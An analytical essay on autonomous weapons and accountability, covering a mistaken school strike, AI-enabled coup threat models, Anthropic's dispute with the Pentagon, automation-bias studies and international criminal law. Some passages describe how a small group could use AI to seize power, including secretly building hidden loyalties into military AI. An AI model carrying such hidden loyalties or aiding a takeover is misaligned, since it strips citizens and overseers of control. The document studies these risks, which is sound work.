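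The wrong entry sent missiles to the school, and decisions made higher up explain why nobody caught the error. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first day, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of those teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts about it, but the cuts and the compressed schedule applied to every target on the list, so they were in effect standing rules.

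The account relies on unnamed officials, but it agrees with other findings. The Los Angeles Times reports that United Nations investigators concluded the United States had not taken every possible step to check what the building was before attacking it. The Pentagon's own report may not settle much soon. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials wanted to delay its release until after the elections, while both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release.

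### What an army loses with its soldiers

The public knows this much about Minab because people were involved at every stage, and some of them talked. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all handle targets. Any of them can refuse an order they believe is unlawful, delay it by asking for confirmation, or report it afterwards, and an autonomous force needs fewer of them.

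A simple calculation gives some idea of what this costs. If each of *n* people has a probability *q* of refusing or reporting an unlawful order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each of 100 soldiers independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is 87 per cent. With five drone operators and the same individual chance, it is just under 10 per cent.

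Real soldiers don't decide independently, because one refusal may encourage others and fear of punishment may silence everybody. A single refusal may not stop an attack, although a single report can expose it. The formula also leaves out that anyone planning a crime can choose five loyal operators much more easily than a hundred loyal soldiers.

Governments have fallen or survived because of such refusals. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

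In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that most people will go only so far in harming others. He imagines AI steering and coordinating millions of armed drones. Such a force might defeat any army, and could also crush dissent at home by following every citizen. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command it without anyone else's cooperation. He doesn't call for a ban, because democracies may need the same weapons to defend themselves against autocracies, but he wants democracies to proceed with great caution.

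People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, identifies three ways in which advanced AI could remove that need. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could secretly build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army believes are neutral. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover. Automated weapons make the first two far more dangerous, and a plotter wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

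Nothing in service in late 2026 comes close to Amodei's drone army. The largest well-documented swarm in combat had three aircraft, and piloted drones need crews of several people. Amodei is forecasting what would happen if those crews disappeared. The scenario in the Forethought paper requires a smaller force, but its drones would still have to hold buildings, guard prisoners and deal with crowds, which flying bombs can't do. Current drones may, however, be good enough to deter loyal troops from coming to a government's rescue.

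### Would soldiers really refuse?

Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard, because they also commit atrocities. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. A drone doesn't kill out of revenge. But a few soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and the villagers, got some of the villagers out and reported the killing. Removing soldiers from an attack removes the people who exceed their orders along with those who refuse them. Autonomy should therefore reduce violence against civilians if it usually starts with angry or frightened troops, but make it worse if it starts with the orders.

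Engineers could also build drones that refuse some orders. A block on strikes inside the army's own country, for example, would be fairly simple to program and would make the drones much less useful for a coup. Refusing unlawful orders in general is far harder, because the software would have to recognise the facts that make an order unlawful, and drones can't reliably detect even a surrender. In a November 2026 test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, leading AI models were also inconsistent in refusing to mark military targets in images, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

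If drones are programmed to refuse certain orders, a leader who can order a software update can have that block removed from every drone overnight, whereas he would have to persuade or replace soldiers one by one. The block protects the public from a leader only if he can't change the software alone, for instance because a court or parliament must also approve the update.

Drones still need people. RUSI's account of Ukrainian drone units includes drivers, engineers and bomb assemblers, and the American swarm exercises needed a crew to change batteries. All of these people could stop work, but they would often have less reason to than a pilot who sees the target on a screen, because someone charging a battery at a depot may never learn what the drone will hit.

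It is harder to hide the general purpose of a product from its suppliers, and few suppliers can make the most advanced products. Suppliers might therefore have more power to refuse than any single soldier.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic tested that power in 2026. Its AI model Claude was the first from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Claude provided Maven's language features, which let staff ask about the data in ordinary words and request possible courses of action. According to Defense One (2026), Claude was only one part of Maven at Central Command. Anthropic had agreed to most military uses. Its two remaining prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, did not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to help people select targets.

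The Pentagon wanted those two prohibitions removed as well. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline from a later court opinion. In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also keeps contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

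Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Its lawsuit claimed that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had given it no chance to contest the blacklisting. The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of its views. The Pentagon says a private company should not be able to constrain military action, and that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude could leave commanders unsure what it would do, or even disable military systems during an operation.

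Each side has a reasonable point, but about a different question. If Claude makes too many mistakes to choose targets, a contract that permits it to do so won't make it any better at it. The Pentagon's concern is who gets to make that judgment, and an army that has built a supplier's model into its systems has good reason to worry about losing it during a battle. But the label went further than ending the relationship. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that Judge Rita Lin, who temporarily blocked the label in March, said a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude".

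The courts have since split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. In August Lin ruled that the designation under one law was illegal retaliation against a critic. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. It noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and found that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might alter the model to keep it from performing tasks the department considered authorised.

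This reasoning matters for machines designed to refuse certain orders. The engineer may see the refusal as a safeguard, but the army that bought the machine sees a component that someone outside the army might cause to fail. The Pentagon may exclude a supplier for that reason as long as the ruling stands.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.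 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably hear the case because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in a November 20 interview that it no longer used Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That description is broader than the two prohibitions in Anthropic's court filing.

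Anthropic's refusal did little to check military power. The Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran in late March, a month after the refusal, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply its classified networks. Michael has said that the department will never again depend on a single AI model, so the next supplier to refuse will have even less leverage.

The Pentagon would find it harder to replace several suppliers that refuse the same thing than to replace one. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic partly over a similar limit. OpenAI doesn't explain in its summary who decides whether a use breaks the rule, or what the company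 could do if the Pentagon disagreed.

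## Automation bias in the people who supervise weapons

A contract that bars software from directing weapons works only if the people directing the weapons notice when the software is wrong, and often they don't. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its failure to raise an alert, without enough checking. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's correct advice. Both matter more when one person supervises many drones, because that person's habits of trust or distrust affect every strike the drones make.

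### Acting on wrong advice and missing what nobody flags

An operator who approves a strike on a grain trailer because the screen labels it "rocket launcher" has acted on wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission. A supervisor who watches a swarm, sees no warning and lets the same strike go ahead has made an error of omission. A human in the loop, who must approve each attack, is mostly at risk of errors of commission, while a human on the loop, who can only stop attacks, is mostly at risk of errors of omission.

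People accept wrong advice partly because checking takes effort and usually changes nothing. If a check takes one minute and the machine is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, an operator spends almost 17 hours checking for each error found. Time pressure makes skipping the check more tempting. In a nine-country experiment described below, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, which gave them seven seconds instead of ten and hid more of the picture. The shorter time may therefore explain only part of the difference.

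Errors of omission begin with reliance, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as the tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. The habit is reasonable because, as *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out, never overriding a consistently reliable system gives perfect results. Someone who has stopped checking can therefore look like an excellent supervisor until the system fails.

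Attention also fades when faults are rare. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews studies showing that people can't sustain efficient attention for hours, and that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. A supervisor may keep looking at the screen without thinking about what is on it.

### Why a better machine leaves errors that are harder to catch

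A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in one experiment detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they detected fewer than when they did the task by hand.

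The share of strikes that go wrong is the machine's error rate times the share of its errors that the supervisor misses. Because the machine makes fewer errors, wrong strikes may not become more common even if those errors are harder to catch.

| Classifier | Error rate | Share of errors the supervisor misses | Wrong strikes per 1,000 | Wrong strikes the supervisor stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre, normal conditions | 10% | 30% | 30 | 70 |
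| Good, normal conditions | 1% | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| Mediocre, first snow | 50% | 30% | 150 | 350 |
| Good, first snow | 50% | 70% | 350 | 150 |

*Illustrative numbers per 1,000 proposed strikes.*

In normal conditions the good classifier is clearly safer, even though its supervisor misses more than twice the share of errors. But that supervisor stops only three wrong strikes in 1,000. An army that defends the weapon by saying a person is watching it is making a weak argument, because nearly all of the safety comes from the classifier.

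In the first snow, both classifiers are wrong half the time, and the supervisor who had learned to trust the good one lets through more than twice as many errors. Supervisors would eventually become more suspicious, but perhaps slowly. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which people's trust depended on how reliable the automation was at the start and didn't follow later changes, even though they received immediate feedback. Someone supervising drones may wait hours to learn what a strike hit. Automation bias therefore makes supervisors slower to notice a shared error.

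### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Much of the experimental evidence on automation bias in military decisions comes from one task, which Horowitz and Kahn gave to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024).

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these, they gave a first answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

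People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. The advice was random, so it contradicted their first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they changed nearly half of the answers that it contradicted.

People in Horowitz and Kahn's study relied on the AI most if they knew a little about the technology. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the range and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. In their account, beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and experienced people know when to question it.

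The results fit that explanation, but they don't establish that the middle group was more biased. Relying heavily on advice is a mistake only when the advice is bad, and the figures count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues used the same task but separated good advice from bad. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take the survey, and 236 completed it. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

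The bias measure used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong |
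| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The adjusted figures are about twice the first ones, mainly because they leave out rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could follow a wrong recommendation. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

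The study calls the last row algorithm aversion, but the figure probably overstates it. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 reported. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were right at first and kept their answer were apparently counted as rejecting good advice, even though they had nothing to change.

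The groups may therefore differ in ways that these percentages don't show. During practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer after wrong advice about one time in ten and civilians about one time in three, a wider gap than the published one. The cadets would also have needed correcting less often, so the near-identical figures for aversion don't show that both groups were equally resistant to help when they needed it.

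Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the source as extensively tested, while it made little difference whether the source was a person or an AI. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. Such trust would be sensible in a real unit if the testing had been honest, but in the experiment the "tested" source was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were relying on the description. An army that buys drones because of the maker's accuracy claims could have the same problem.

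The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The researchers argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That's true, but trust in AI advice may depend on it. Cadets also aren't operators, and they answered a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for very little course credit, without danger or fatigue. The study didn't test errors of omission, because people who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers. Its results are therefore more relevant to a soldier who approves targets one by one than to one who watches a swarm and is supposed to interrupt it.

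### Simulated drone strikes

People deferred to a machine much more often in two experiments in which they had to decide whether to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial pictures in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second. A mark on each picture showed whether it contained enemies or civilians. The researchers then showed one picture again without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried.

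The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and a robot told them that it could make mistakes. After the participants answered, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent when the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, conducted online with 423 participants, people reversed their answer in 67 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

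Giving way was more reasonable than these results suggest. When two observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to go with whichever is right more often. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so they were right to switch given what they believed. Their mistake was believing the robot was better without good evidence, since nobody told them whether any answer had been correct. Commanders who launch drones without radios would also know little about how often the software had been right.

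People were more willing to change "enemies" to "civilians" than the reverse. Bad advice to hold fire may therefore persuade people more than bad advice to kill, at least when they have just seen pictures of children.

The experiments probably exaggerate how often trained crews would defer to a machine. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real target identification and recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police. Nobody appears to have published such a replication. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of studies on AI that explains its advice, nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used workers on an online marketplace who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence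 for bias was much weaker or absent.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Trained crews have trusted a weapon too much in combat. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with AEGIS, which the Navy uses on warships. Both systems can detect, identify and fire on a threat without human input while a person watches. In a semi-automatic mode, software identifies and ranks targets, but a person must order the shot.

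During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, and three people died. In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and the human in the loop confirmed an attack on a target that Patriot had wrongly identified.

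The Army had encouraged crews to behave this way. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Crews trained with rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them another reason to trust it. An assessment quoted in the CSET paper described operators as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures and criticised Patriot's displays and software.

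It is therefore only partly accurate to describe the shootdowns as a bias in the operators' minds. Kahn and colleagues make the relevant distinction in their West Point study. If an army's procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in decisions higher up. The Patriot crews were following a standing rule, so replacing them with more sceptical people would have helped only if the Army had also allowed those people to hesitate. (The next section discusses who gets the blame.)

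### AEGIS and the USS Vincennes

The Navy gave its crews more to do. Several sailors take part in identifying a radar contact, and they can do it by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual quoted in the CSET paper warned that the equipment that signals an aircraft to identify itself might be faulty, and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, crews had to assume that the contact was an enemy, which made shooting more likely even under a doctrine that favoured human judgement.

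On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to the CSET paper, AEGIS worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

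The West Point study cites this as an example of algorithm aversion and says the crew rejected the correct output. The CSET paper says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. In either case, the crew introduced a mistake when they were supposed to prevent one. If they saw that AEGIS had identified an airliner and overruled it, they needed better reasons to trust the system. If the information never registered with them, more trust might not have helped, and the problem was stress or how the information reached them.

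The Patriot and AEGIS cases don't settle how much control to leave to people. There were only a few accidents, the two services faced different threats, and the manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it doesn't show what that crew had learned. A fair comparison would also count the mistakes that sailors or Patriot crews prevented, which rarely make the news.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

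The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they followed bad advice less often. But the researchers didn't assign cadets to training at random, and among the people in the study, neither knowledge of AI nor opinions about it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The academy may attract careful people, or cadets may try harder at a military task. In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that among people who did poorly on the practice tasks, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This measure separates good changes of answer from bad ones, so it is better evidence than the number of changed answers, but people who know about AI may differ in other ways too.

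Interface design can make automation bias worse, but there is less evidence that better design can fix the problem. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed readings on an Air France airliner and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, amid so many alerts that it was very hard to recognise what was happening. In December 2023 the carmaker Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent warnings for drivers who relied too much on its driver-assistance software. Four months later the American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation that also covered the update. The CSET paper, which describes both cases, found it unclear whether Tesla's changes had worked. More warnings may not help someone supervising a drone swarm, because the software can't warn about errors it doesn't detect, and those are the most dangerous.

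Making a machine seem less human does little to reduce automation bias. In the second simulated-strike experiment, people reversed their answers 68 per cent of the time when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65 per cent when a plain machine displayed its disagreement in a text box. The West Point study cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs get people to question the output and verify it independently.

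Independent verification is more promising, but its value depends on what people can check the AI's advice against. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But in both the aircraft and the simulated-strike experiments, people committed to an answer before any advice arrived, and many still abandoned it. Thinking first is probably not enough if people have nothing to check afterwards, and the simulated-strike participants had only a fading memory of a mark.

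Drone crews would need a second source of information, such as another drone's camera or a recent report from the ground. A second person looking at the same screen adds less. Two reviewers who each miss half of the errors independently will together miss a quarter, but they may still miss half if they both trust the same wrong labels.

An army could plant test errors so that supervisors regularly encounter faults and don't expect the machine to be right every time. Airport security software similarly adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. If a supervisor reviews 100 recommendations a day from a machine that is wrong once in 5,000, a real error comes up every 50 days on average. Two planted errors a day would give the supervisor a reason to look carefully every day. The army could also use them to measure how many faults the supervisor misses, which it otherwise learns only after something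 goes wrong.

Only indirect evidence supports planting errors in weapon systems. People catch more failures when automation is less reliable, but planted errors may not have the same effect, especially if supervisors learn to recognise them. The system would also need a reliable way to prevent live weapons from firing at planted targets.

Showing supervisors how well they are doing may make them rely more on automation. In the experiment reported in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, feedback made people follow an aid's warnings more and also rely more on the absence of warnings, with both a more sensitive and a less sensitive aid. That is useful if the aid deserves more trust, but it won't make an overconfident supervisor cautious.

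More human control doesn't always make a system safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. She argues that armed forces are well placed to reduce bias because they control training, testing and doctrine, but the Patriot case shows that they can also use that control to teach crews to trust a system too much. Her F/A-18 example also depends on years of experience with a narrow task, and choosing targets among civilians is much less predictable than a catapult launch.

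### Nobody appears to have tested an armed swarm

No published study appears to have measured automation bias in people supervising an armed swarm. The closest work involves unarmed drones. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) showed videos of drone missions to online workers and to seven people with experience of autonomous aircraft, and paused the videos to ask what they thought was happening. One of its aims was to learn how people see the situation when a drone gives them incorrect information. Because the participants only watched recordings, the study couldn't test whether they would have stepped in.

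Other studies are only indirectly relevant. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), the median trust rating rose from 2 to 4 out of 5 when software limited a failed drone's influence on the rest of the swarm, but trust ratings don't measure whether people would have caught the failure themselves. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) examined an imperfect decision aid in a simulated drone task, but the task was avoiding collisions. Hunt and colleagues asked participants to spot a vanished drone, but gave them no automated advice to follow or reject.

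An experiment on armed swarms would need trained operators, a simulated swarm that attacks unless they stop it, and a few wrong targets that trigger no alert. It could compare how many wrong strikes the operators stop when they supervise 5, 20 and 100 drones, and record whether they halt the whole swarm after spotting one error or cancel only that strike. It would have to run for several hours, because attention has little time to fade during a 12-minute survey.

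## Who is responsible for an unlawful attack

When one person supervises 100 drones and lets a wrong strike go ahead, whether that is an honest mistake or a crime depends mainly on what the person knew and could have done. A prosecutor can ask the same about everyone who shaped the strike before launch. Autonomy makes a case harder to prove because it spreads knowledge and control among several people, none of whom may have had enough of either to be convicted.

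People can be convicted under international criminal law in two main ways. They can be liable directly for launching or ordering an unlawful attack, or as superiors for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates.

### How a commander becomes liable for other people's crimes

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. Under Article 28 of the ICC's *Rome Statute*, its founding treaty, prosecutors who charge a military commander with command responsibility have to prove that:

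- the commander had effective control over the forces concerned
- those forces committed a crime that the court can try
- the commander knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly

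Suppose a captain hears that one of her drone crews has been attacking civilian cars. If she does nothing and the crew does it again, she can go to prison for attacks she never ordered. She may also be liable if she didn't know about the attacks but should have, perhaps because videos of them were circulating in her own headquarters. Civilian superiors, such as the head of an arms company, are harder to convict, because a prosecutor must show that they knew of their subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

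An older version of the rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war. The ICRC's text of *Article 86* (1977) makes superiors liable for failing to take all feasible measures against a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or should have concluded from the information they had that it was happening or going to happen. The ICRC summarises Article 87 as requiring commanders to prevent grave breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress and report them.

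### Distance and the Bemba case

A commander's distance from events can weaken the case against him. Jean-Pierre Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese armed movement that sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic in October 2002. In 2016, trial judges found that these troops had murdered, raped and pillaged, convicted Bemba as their commander, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Two years later, appeal judges at the ICC (2018) reversed the conviction by three votes to two.

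The majority limited a commander's duty to what the commander can actually do. Commanders don't have to take every conceivable measure. They may consider the effect on military operations and choose the least disruptive step that is reasonably likely to work. To convict, judges must identify a specific step that a diligent commander in the same position would have taken. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced, as a "remote commander", in investigating crimes in a foreign country.

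The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists remoteness as only one of seven errors, so the decision doesn't excuse every distant commander. The two dissenting judges thought the majority had accepted Bemba's account uncritically, because he couldn't name any investigation that he had tried and found impossible. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that distinctions based on location could let remote commanders avoid their duties. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the majority required quite little of commanders, given that the treaty requires "all" necessary measures.

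Once a drone without a radio is launched, its commander has less power than Bemba had, because nobody can see through its camera or call it back. But the commander had full control before launch and chose to give it up. A court that considered only the flight would reward armies for removing radios. In a separate opinion for the ICC (2018), Chile Eboe-Osuji, one of the majority judges, treats endangerment as the "ultimate anchor" of criminal responsibility. If commanders are responsible for the dangers they create, a court should judge them by what they could have done before launch.

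The other two majority judges argued in a joint opinion (ICC, 2018) that senior commanders can't effectively control hundreds or thousands of individual soldiers, and may in principle rely on the officers below them to do it. A swarm removes those officers. If one soldier directs 100 drones, a senior commander can rely only on that soldier, who has no subordinates to help control them.

### Why a drone is not a subordinate

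Command responsibility is hard to apply to a drone because it requires someone other than the commander to have committed a crime. A crime involves a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, and software has no mind. If a drone kills soldiers who are surrendering, the killing may be unlawful, but the drone has not committed a crime that its commander failed to prevent. The commander can ground the drone or have engineers correct its software, but can't punish it.

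The treaties are written as if subordinates are human. Médecins Sans Frontières' guide to the rules, *duty of commanders*, says a commander's duty covers members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control". A lawyer could argue that drones are among the "forces" in Article 28, but would still have to show that the drones committed crimes. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes military machines as shifting from tools to teammates, but no court can try a machine.

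Replacing crews with drones takes away the route to liability that has the lower standard of knowledge. A commander who carelessly fails to notice that his crews are shooting at ambulances can be guilty, because he should have known. If he is equally careless with drones, prosecutors will usually have to prove what he actually knew. Command responsibility still applies to the people around the drone, so a commander may be liable if a planner or launcher under his control commits a crime with it.

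### Liability for launching or ordering the attack

Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Those who order such attacks are liable along with those who carry them out. Those who help are also liable, but under narrower conditions.

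Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they want to cause it or are aware it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without good reason. The table shows how these standards apply to a soldier who launches a drone along a road.

| What the soldier thinks | Mental state | Could the ICC convict for the launch? |
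|---|---|---|
| The drone should hit civilian cars | Intent | Yes |
| It is aimed at military trucks but will certainly kill civilians too | Knowledge | Yes, if the soldier knows the harm will be clearly excessive |
| It may well hit civilian cars instead of trucks, but that is a risk worth taking | Recklessness | Usually not |
| Nothing, though a careful soldier would have checked for civilian traffic | Negligence | No |

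Other courts may apply a different standard. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, the commander of the Bosnian Serb forces that had besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges held that recklessness was enough to prove a wilful attack on civilians. A soldier who recklessly uses an unreliable drone might therefore be guilty under one court's law but not under another's.

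Castellanos-Jankiewicz predicts that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a drone that nobody can observe kills someone unforeseeably. That is probably right for a single drone, but deaths become easier to foresee when many drones fly.

Suppose each drone independently has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. A soldier who launches one can honestly expect that it won't. With 100 drones, the chance of at least one such strike is 87 per cent, and with 300 it is 99.8 per cent. Someone who knows the error rate and launches 300 can hardly claim to be surprised when a civilian vehicle is hit. The launch may still be lawful if the expected harm is proportionate. Artillery crews, too, often know that a long bombardment will kill some civilians.

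The result also depends on what counts as an attack. If the launch of 300 drones is a single attack, the soldier knew it would almost certainly hit civilians. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, the soldier knew of only a 2 per cent risk in each. The ICRC's reading is meant to make people more careful before launch, but a defence lawyer could use it to argue that the soldier never had the required knowledge.

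Wrong strikes caused by a shared fault are even harder to prosecute. If 300 drones share a fault that has a 2 per cent chance of making them all fail together, the chance of any wrong strike stays at 2 per cent however many fly. A commander could take a small risk of 300 wrong strikes without knowing, in the legal sense, that even one would happen. An offence of reckless deployment would cover this case better than existing crimes do.

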